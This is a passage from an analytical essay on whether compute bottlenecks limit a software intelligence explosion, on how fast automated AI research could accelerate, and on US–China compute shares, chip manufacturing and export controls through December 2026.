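Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that these estimates overstate the bottleneck. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company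 were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

Davidson also notes that ρ tends to be closer to zero over long periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may have nowhere to put the new workers, but over the years it can reorganise. Automated researchers who think very quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. AI could also improve by several routes, such as better data, better tools around a model or better use of small experiments. If even one of these needs little compute, researchers can concentrate on it.

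Some of these arguments weaken the existing estimates without showing that the true value is higher. If nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range, the bottleneck could also be worse than expected. Davidson's range for ρ, -0.2 to 0, depends heavily on his judgement about the maximum speed of progress. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and he doubts ceilings below 30. Someone who finds a ceiling of 10 believable would get a ρ of about -0.3.

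Davidson tentatively puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. He also argues that it matters little whether the substitution parameter is -0.2 or 0 until the amount of thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. That may be true of whether progress becomes very fast, but the parameter matters earlier in a contest between two laboratories. With 1,000 times as many researchers, research would go 10 times as fast at -0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0, and a threefold difference in speed is large for two competitors.

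#### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that AI research would progress 25 times as fast with 1,000 times as much talent and every AI as productive as the best human researchers. Its scenario has 30 times as many AI researchers as human ones, each working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland combined three methods to reach the estimate, relying mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. They warn that the forecast depends substantially on intuition. A newer model replaced it in December 2025.

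With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in researchers produces a 25-fold speed-up if ρ is about -0.04. If a top researcher is worth ten ordinary ones, the increase is effectively ten-thousandfold, and the same speed-up implies a ρ of about -0.14. Both values fall within Davidson's range, but this is weak confirmation because he also relied partly on the views of AI researchers.

The AI Futures Project concludes from its estimate that even two to four times as much human talent would barely help China. This doesn't follow from the 25-fold figure alone. In the equal-weights formula, the values of ρ that fit the figure also imply that four times as many researchers would almost double the pace of research. The group's better evidence is that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If that ratio reflects how much each contributes and ρ is 0, four times the talent speeds up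 research by only about 20%. But under the same assumptions, a thousand times the talent speeds it up less than threefold. The claim that more human talent would barely help today is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that automated talent will soon help a great deal, unless AI researchers can replace experiments in ways that people can't.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the disagreement about ρ concerns how large experiments need to be. If researchers can test ideas on tiny models, a fixed stock of chips allows an enormous number of tests. If a promising idea only shows its value in a large model, the same chips allow far fewer useful tests. Better software doesn't necessarily increase that number, because the largest models keep growing too.

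In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how he and his colleagues sorted the major improvements to language models since about 2017 into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. The most important one, the transformer, is the basic design of today's language models and belongs in the second group. At large scale, it achieves the same results as earlier designs with 10 to 50 times less compute. Josephson estimates that improvements in the second group account for perhaps 99% of the total gain in efficiency.

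His team also tested several techniques on a small language model. Three that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. So a laboratory with few chips can still make progress, but it may miss the largest gains. The test model had only 165 million parameters, and the team did not repeat the tests at other sizes, so the classification rests largely on earlier literature. The review also left out techniques for improving a model after its initial training, which often rely on many experiments with smaller models.

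Davidson argues against the idea that research depends on near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments close to the largest size. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

Josephson thinks this overlooks how much larger a "small" experiment has become. A test on a few hundred modern chips uses little compute compared with training a leading model, but far more than anyone had for such tests several years ago. Tests of that size may reveal which ideas will work in large models. Both could be right about the past. Laboratories may not need experiments close to the size of their largest models, but they may still need experiments that keep getting bigger, and a fixed stock of chips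 can't run many of those.

Cunningham and colleagues also discuss the possibility that laboratories found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. The bottleneck would then be less severe than the historical record suggests. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

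Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. This makes the past rate of improvement a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve by inventing algorithms. They might also be good at producing data, but that task may have different limits.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A laboratory that automates its research could become ten times as productive and then slow down as the easy ideas run out. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

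Ho and Whitfill show that fixed compute makes this condition harder to meet. Forethought's central estimate, 1.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research effort, is just enough for acceleration. But if compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the effort. At ρ = 0, the return falls by two-thirds, to 0.4, so acceleration could die out even without a ceiling on speed. The top of Forethought's range, 3.6, would still be enough after the same reduction.

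Davidson replies that more efficient software also allows more experiments. If the number of useful experiments grows as fast as the number of automated researchers, this reduction largely disappears. The dispute then depends on whether experiments can remain small.

#### The condition

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for ρ. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the result is greater than 1:

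return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They find that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to this score.

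Whether research can accelerate also depends on how much each extra point speeds it up. Research effort has had to triple every year to keep progress going, and so far that growth has come largely from new staff and new chips. For AI to supply the growth by itself, a gain of seven points has to triple research effort, which means each point has to add about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point, though they inferred this figure from a survey rather than measuring it directly. According to the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, another recent Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than the company's leading model of February 2025, when its coding agent first appeared and the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. A fourfold gain over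 16 points compounds from about 9% per point. At 15% per point, engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger. Chan, Winter and colleagues reached a similar judgement the same month. The conclusion is plausible but sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If this is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration drops to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it.

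Other adjustments would lower the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers probably overstated their gains. In a survey by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. Speeding up engineers also doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. If people's work makes up a third of research effort and ρ is 0, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point. However, an average over the past two years may be too low for today's models, because each new generation seems to help researchers more than the last.

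#### What the laboratories report

Figures the companies published in 2026 show a rapid increase in the use of AI for research. According to the paper's summary, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by humans and by its models, Mythos Preview did better than the humans in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

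All these figures come from companies that sell the systems, and none directly measures how fast algorithms are improving. An eightfold increase in code, for example, need not produce an eightfold increase in discoveries. OpenAI's figure is the most interesting because chips used for coding are unavailable for experiments or training. But a share that grows 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and the company's statement does not give the current share.

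Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. With their other numbers, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers before the acceleration could sustain itself. At the lower end of the range, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. The factor combines results from two older studies of different tasks and models, so it may be out of date.

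METR compared AI agents with human contributors at speeding up the training of a small language model. The humans' work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of compute. The agents' results came from a single run, but they fit the idea that current systems quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle. If so, a larger automated staff would be much less valuable than the formula suggests.

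Forecasters have given acceleration a modest chance. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups answered in 2025, before most of the company figures above existed.

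#### What more chips can and can't do

A large stock of chips doesn't guarantee that acceleration will sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI progress like an epidemic, which grows if each patient infects more than one other person. Similarly, AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. In Burtsev's basic model, extra compute speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether it amplifies itself.

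The time it takes to build a new model also limits how fast capability can grow. If each gain in capability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes three months, gains can grow at most about fivefold in a year. More chips can bring a laboratory closer to that limit, but the laboratory must shorten the cycle to exceed it.

Burtsev also finds that several laboratories together can cross the threshold when none could do so alone. For example, if each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 as much further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 as much at the other, neither would cross the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1, so together they accelerate. Their acceleration depends on ideas spreading between them, so a leader that shut itself off to protect its advantage could end its own acceleration.

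A self-sustaining acceleration can also end. Suppose half the compute for training a model goes to a step that AI can improve and half to a step it can't. Eliminating the first step's compute would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

### How the bottleneck changes the value of an early start

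A compute bottleneck slows an early leader in building a software lead and makes that lead worth less against a rival with more chips.

The earlier illustration shows both effects. Suppose that a laboratory automates its research and gains the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, while its rival continues at today's pace, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year. If we ignore copying and diminishing returns, the laboratory builds a 25-fold software lead in about five weeks at ρ = 0, almost four months at ρ = -0.2 and about 13 months at ρ = -0.5. These times allow for the rival's own progress. At ρ = -0.5, for example, the leader makes about 3.8 years of progress at today's pace in a year, while the rival makes one. The lead therefore grows by about 2.8 years, slightly less than the 2.9 years needed for a 25-fold lead.

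Now suppose the rival automates its research later, after building up five times as much compute as the early leader. The leader keeps its 25-fold advantage in running AI researchers. At ρ = 0, the two have equal research input. At ρ = -0.2, the rival has about 1.3 times as much, and at ρ = -0.5, about 1.8 times as much. The early leader still has better software, but in the last two cases the rival is catching up.

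If ρ is positive, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, thinking can replace experiments so easily that an early start may matter far more than the number of chips. At ρ = 0, an early start can outweigh a moderate disadvantage in compute, but offsetting a 16-to-1 disadvantage would take a 256-fold software lead. At around -0.2, early automation produces a large burst of progress, after which the number of chips increasingly determines who moves faster. At -0.5 or below, an early start increases speed at most fourfold, and a rival with more than four times as much compute does more research once it has also automated.

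The evidence doesn't rule out any of these cases, but a moderate bottleneck seems more likely than none. Laboratories spend more on compute than on people, and many of the largest past gains appeared only in big models. But a ceiling of four for unlimited superhuman researchers seems low, because they could find many ways to run experiments with less compute. If ρ is slightly negative, an early intelligence explosion would favour the United States mainly because it also has the most chips. A bottleneck would slow the explosion, but it would also make it harder for China to compensate for its shortage of chips with talent or better algorithms. If China later had several times as many chips as the United States, the bottleneck would instead make an American lead in software harder to keep.

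## Which countries hold the compute, and how fast that can change

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Chinese factories make too few AI chips to close the gap this decade, so a quick shift would have to come from chips that China buys, rents or smuggles.

National shares of compute are hard to measure. A data centre in Malaysia can belong to a Singaporean company, run on American chips and train a Chinese model. Its compute counts as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use.

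### The shares in 2026

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and all other countries 10%. In May 2025, Epoch AI found almost the same split when it compared the performance of AI clusters, which are groups of chips that work together.

Estimates from 2026 put China's share lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a method that traces chips through customs records and includes chips made in China. By this method, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a different Epoch AI database, which tracks who owns the chips, and puts China at about 11% of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts of power.

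| Date | Source | What it measures | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Futures Project | Advanced chips suitable for AI | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| May 2025 | Epoch AI | Performance of AI clusters | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| 2026 | Europe 2031 | Power capacity, by owner | Not given | About 11% | Not given |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

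The apparent fall in China's share may be due entirely to differences in method. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

Estimates of China's total compute vary widely. They are measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress expects 1.7 million at the end of 2026, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* implies about 3.6 million in November 2026, counting only clusters large enough to train leading models but including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the highest figure is right, the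 American lead is about half what the lowest one implies.

Counting chips instead of computing power also makes China look stronger. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Many of China's chips were made by Huawei or were weaker models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so the gap in computing power was larger.

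There is no good estimate for the Gulf states. The data graphics site Voronoi (2025) ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents on about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as powerful as 120 H100s, so the figure almost certainly includes data centres that don't exist yet. In Epoch AI's customs estimate, the Gulf shares the remaining 18% with Europe, Japan and everyone else, which probably puts it behind China. War could also disrupt the Gulf's plans. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and reduce Gulf investment in AI.

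### Why past accumulation protects a leader less than it seems

A country's share of all existing chips, the stock, can change quickly if its share of newly installed chips, the flow, changes and the total is growing fast. If the world's stock grows by a factor of G in a year, then:

share of stock after one year = old share × 1/G + share of new chips × (1 − 1/G)

Suppose a country with 10% of the world's compute starts receiving 50% of all new installations. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the country holds 38% of it after one year, because only 30% of the stock predates the change. If the stock grows 1.3-fold a year, 77% of it predates the change, and the country holds only 19%.

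| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 38% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 2.5-fold | 34% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 1.3-fold | 19% | 26% | 32% | 39% |

Global AI compute has actually grown at the fast rate in this example. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that more recent growth is closer to 2.5-fold. Growth may slow further, because companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes.

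At the current rate of growth, the chips a country already owns can preserve its lead for only a year or two. The American advantage depends much more on access to future chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's entire stock in Stanford HAI's count. If growth slows sharply, the existing stock will matter more, and followers will find it harder to catch up by buying new chips.

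So far, China's share of new chips has been about as small as its share of existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones, and that export controls made Chinese companies' compute about 60% more expensive. If both estimates are right, American companies added about 6.4 times as much compute. A lack of money also limits China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

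### Why Chinese factories make so little AI compute

An AI chip has two main components, and China has trouble making either. Logic dies do the calculations, and adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) store the data and deliver it fast enough that the dies don't sit idle.

Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon wafers. Export controls keep them out of China, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower, costlier and riskier. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until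 at least 2030.

A second problem is yield, the fraction of dies that work. One defect can ruin a die, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. At a defect density where half of 400-square-millimetre dies work, for example, only about 32% of 665-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei shrank its dies by about this much between its main AI chip of 2025 and the Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did so because TSMC had made many of the earlier dies, while the new ones come mostly from SMIC.

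Memory is currently the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining half a million or so will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

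Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and on paper each has only about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Together, Huawei's chips provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects its output in 2028 to be about 1% of Nvidia's.

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
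|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

By 2028, China would have much more memory, but Nvidia's chips would be further ahead, so more memory factories alone would do less to close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories supplied to it that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

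McGuire also argues, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware reports that his analysis shows a widening gap.

Comparisons of raw computing power somewhat understate what Huawei can do. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei also plans to connect 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's current systems connect 72. But distant chips in such a large system can't communicate at full speed, so its performance depends heavily on good software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back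 to Nvidia.

Huawei nevertheless overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

### When China could supply itself

The most optimistic forecasts for China use a fairly low standard, independence from foreign suppliers, which a country can reach while still making far fewer chips than its rival. *Escape Velocity*, by the market research firm Futurum, expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for ordinary memory by 2027, for AI chips in 2027–2028 and for advanced HBM by 2028. It cites Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which grew from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. But it also acknowledges that SMIC has no EUV machines and that some of Huawei's dies came from TSMC.

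Epoch AI therefore estimated how many chips Huawei could produce if China's memory expansion were very successful. It assumed that China's memory factories process 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times the number used for HBM at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large output, but only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

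This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecast of significant Chinese production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s under strict controls. Both forecasts could be wrong if China develops EUV machines sooner. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still saw no prospect of Chinese machines this decade. China might also find a way around EUV, much as it came to dominate electric cars without first mastering combustion engines. CSIS warns that outsiders may not learn of such a breakthrough until one or two years after it happens.

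Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of overall compute will rise to about 15% by 2031, in line with unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. The United States would have roughly 69%, Europe about 5%, and the rest of the world about 11%. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would then fall from about 7 to 1 today to 4.6 to 1. At that rate, China would need well over a decade after 2031 to catch up. It could move much faster once it has its own advanced machines, but if an intelligence explosion happened before 2031, the United States would almost certainly have more chips.

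### Smuggled and rented chips

Factories take years to build, but a company can smuggle a server in weeks and rent one even faster.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI says its estimate is somewhat higher than others, though the ranges overlap, and excludes chips that Chinese customers use abroad.

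Trade statistics offer indirect support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China.

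Renting chips abroad was mostly legal for Chinese companies until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of the compute it could use to train leading models. The second share is higher because rented clusters tend to be larger than clusters of Chinese chips. Most of the rented capacity was in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Institute for Progress similarly estimates the rented share of China's compute at 23%, and had expected rented chips to provide about half of the growth in China's compute in 2027.

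Rented compute is also the easiest kind to lose, because it can pass to other users without any chips moving. After Washington restricted rentals to Chinese users, data centres in Asia tried to sell their spare capacity to American customers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% within weeks, to $7.19.

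### Dependence on Taiwan

The United States owns most of the world's AI chips but relies on TSMC to make them, mainly in Taiwan, and on South Korean memory and Dutch lithography machines. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that manufacturers struggle to meet demand for memory and advanced packaging even without disruptions.

Moving chip production to another country takes years. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and took about five years to start production there, using an older process than its best one in Taiwan.

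A war or blockade that stopped Taiwanese production would almost halt the growth of the world's compute. The United States would keep its lead at first, since it owns most of the existing chips. But Chinese factories might then produce a large share of the few new ones. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute, China has 10, and only China can add more. If China adds 2 units in the first year and doubles its output each year after, it will catch up after five years.

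This assumes that Chinese factories could keep running. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the US economy, so a crisis over Taiwan could hurt China more. Both countries depend on Taiwan, but China's AI industry has less to lose there than it once did because it is already losing access to TSMC.

### Electricity and construction

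China builds power plants and factories quickly, but that can't make up for its shortage of chips, which is its main constraint for now. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2027–2028.

Cheap electricity could in principle let China run less efficient chips, but the savings are small compared with the price of a chip. Suppose a $40,000 chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,400 a year. Free electricity would save about $5,600 over four years, or 14% of the price of the chip. China's advantage therefore comes more from having enough power and being able to connect it quickly than from its low price.

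China's speed in construction could become decisive if the build-out continues for long. ChinaTalk cites a forecast of 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States by the end of 2026. If that doubled every year, it would reach 448 gigawatts after three years, close to the country's current average electricity use. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but at some point power lines, permits and construction workers could limit American growth more than chips do. If China had solved its chip problem by then, it could use its construction speed to gain a larger share of new compute.

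Other countries could gain from the same shortage. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in a few very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it forecasts for Europe in 2031. Many such projects may never be finished.

### Export policy up to December 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for these chips worldwide, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, so data centres in Singapore and elsewhere could keep buying chips and renting them to Chinese companies.

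In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is more advanced than the chips Nvidia could legally export to China before, but it is not Nvidia's best. A January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, a limit of about 890,000 chips, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*. CNAS (2026), another think tank, calculated that the newly permitted exports could be about twice China's own production.

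By the end of May, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, Reuters reports. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so these licences covered roughly as much compute as Huawei makes in 2026, but only about 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. Approval didn't guarantee delivery, because Beijing had reservations too. In July it let AI companies buy H200s to ease a temporary shortage of compute for training, but self-sufficiency remained its aim, according to analysts in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026).

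Policy changed direction again in November 2026, after allegations that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had smuggled Nvidia chips into China. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The same rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC or Samsung, which have begun to pause some shipments.

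The rule has gaps. Chinese companies can still rent data centres in the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* notes. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. It may also be difficult to check what a rented chip is being used for.

In ChinaTalk's model, China's large-scale compute is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of its rented compute that the rule stops. If the rule stopped half, the delay would be five to six months. Chinese models may fall less far behind than Chinese compute, because laboratories can copy some of what their rivals do.

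Early reports suggest the rule is having an effect. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But the rule is only weeks old, and companies may find ways around it.

Enforcement of export controls remains the main uncertainty. Nvidia said on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to verify where their chips are, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening. Congress may require location checks in its annual defence bill.

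### Whether controls act in time

In the forum post described earlier, David Manheim expected chip production policy to come too late if AI takes off soon and to matter little otherwise. For the second claim, he argued that chips go to whoever can make the most money with them, through smuggling or rental if necessary, so a ban works like a tax. He also expected Chinese investment in chipmaking to overwhelm Western production after 2035.

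Erich Grunewald, who has studied Chinese chipmaking, replied that some controls take effect faster than others. A company needs 6–12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6–18 months to train a model on them, so a control on chips begins to affect AI models after one or two years. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer because they first have to reduce factory output. He estimated that such controls, if introduced in 2025, would begin to affect Chinese models around 2030.

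He also thought that Manheim overestimated how fast China could catch up. SMEE, a Chinese maker of lithography machines, had not produced even the more advanced kind of machine that precedes EUV after 23 years in existence. China also did not clearly outspend its rivals. An industry forecast for 2025 put its spending on chipmaking equipment at $38 billion, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined.

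Manheim accepted the timetable and most of the argument about access to chips, but he pointed out that equipment controls that start to work in 2030 are no use to anyone who expects the decisive period before then.

This is a good objection to relying on equipment controls if transformative AI comes soon, but it doesn't apply to controls on existing chips. The November rule appears to have affected Chinese laboratories within weeks, much faster than Grunewald's estimate, because it took away compute they were already renting. Manheim was right that chips still reach buyers who want them badly enough. Smuggling and rental may together account for half of China's compute, although the two estimates were made at different times and with different methods. Even with smuggling and rental, China has only about a tenth of the world's compute.

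### Whether controls help China in the long run

Critics say that export controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are supposed to hold back. Geopolitechs argues that Chinese customers will get used to local chips and developers to local software, so Nvidia may be shut out of the market even if Washington later lifts the controls. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, long argued similarly that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives some evidence of adaptation, describing how Chinese companies have learned to use scarce hardware more efficiently. Epoch AI thinks that feedback from Chinese laboratories could gradually improve Huawei's software.

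The effect on production is less clear. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, and extra orders can't quickly increase the supply of memory or EUV machines. Over a decade, though, guaranteed customers could encourage much more investment. Selling chips to China wouldn't necessarily prevent that investment, since Beijing pursued self-sufficiency even while it allowed purchases of the H200.

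A simple calculation shows when such an acceleration would outweigh the immediate benefit. Suppose that without controls the United States would start with four times China's compute, and that China would reduce this ratio by a factor of 1.2 every year. With controls, the ratio starts at seven, but the boost to Chinese industry raises the yearly factor to 1.3. The American lead is then larger with controls for the first seven years, and China catches up after about seven and a half years with or without them. If controls raise the factor to 1.4 instead, they increase the American lead for only about three and a half years, and China catches up almost two years earlier than without them. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to choose between the two factors. With either one, controls help the United States if AI takes over most AI research within three years, but with a factor of 1.4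 they help China if this happens after five.

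## How much compute a single firm or project can use

No project can use all of its country's chips, because competing companies divide them and each company splits its share among training, experiments and serving customers. A country with fewer chips can therefore make up some of the difference by giving a larger share of them to one project.

### Pooled and divided chips

The AI Futures Project used this idea to test its forecast of an American lead. It put the 2024 national shares of compute at 75% for the United States and 15% for China, a ratio of five to one. The ratio between individual companies was often larger. By the group's estimates, OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. Google had about 15%, but didn't use all of it for AI.

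The group then assumed that China would begin pooling its chips in 2026 and soon have a single national project with 10% of the world's compute, or two-thirds of China's total. American chips would stay divided among companies, but the leading company's share of the world's compute would grow to 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times the Chinese project's share.

The first two rows of the table use the group's numbers. The other two apply the same method to different assumptions, including the lower estimates of China's share from 2026.

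| Who pools | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (OpenAI and DeepSeek) | 5–10% | 1% | 5–10 to 1 |
| China pools two-thirds of a 15% share | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 |
| China pools two-thirds of a 10% share | 15–20% | 6.7% | 2.2–3 to 1 |
| Both countries pool two-thirds | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

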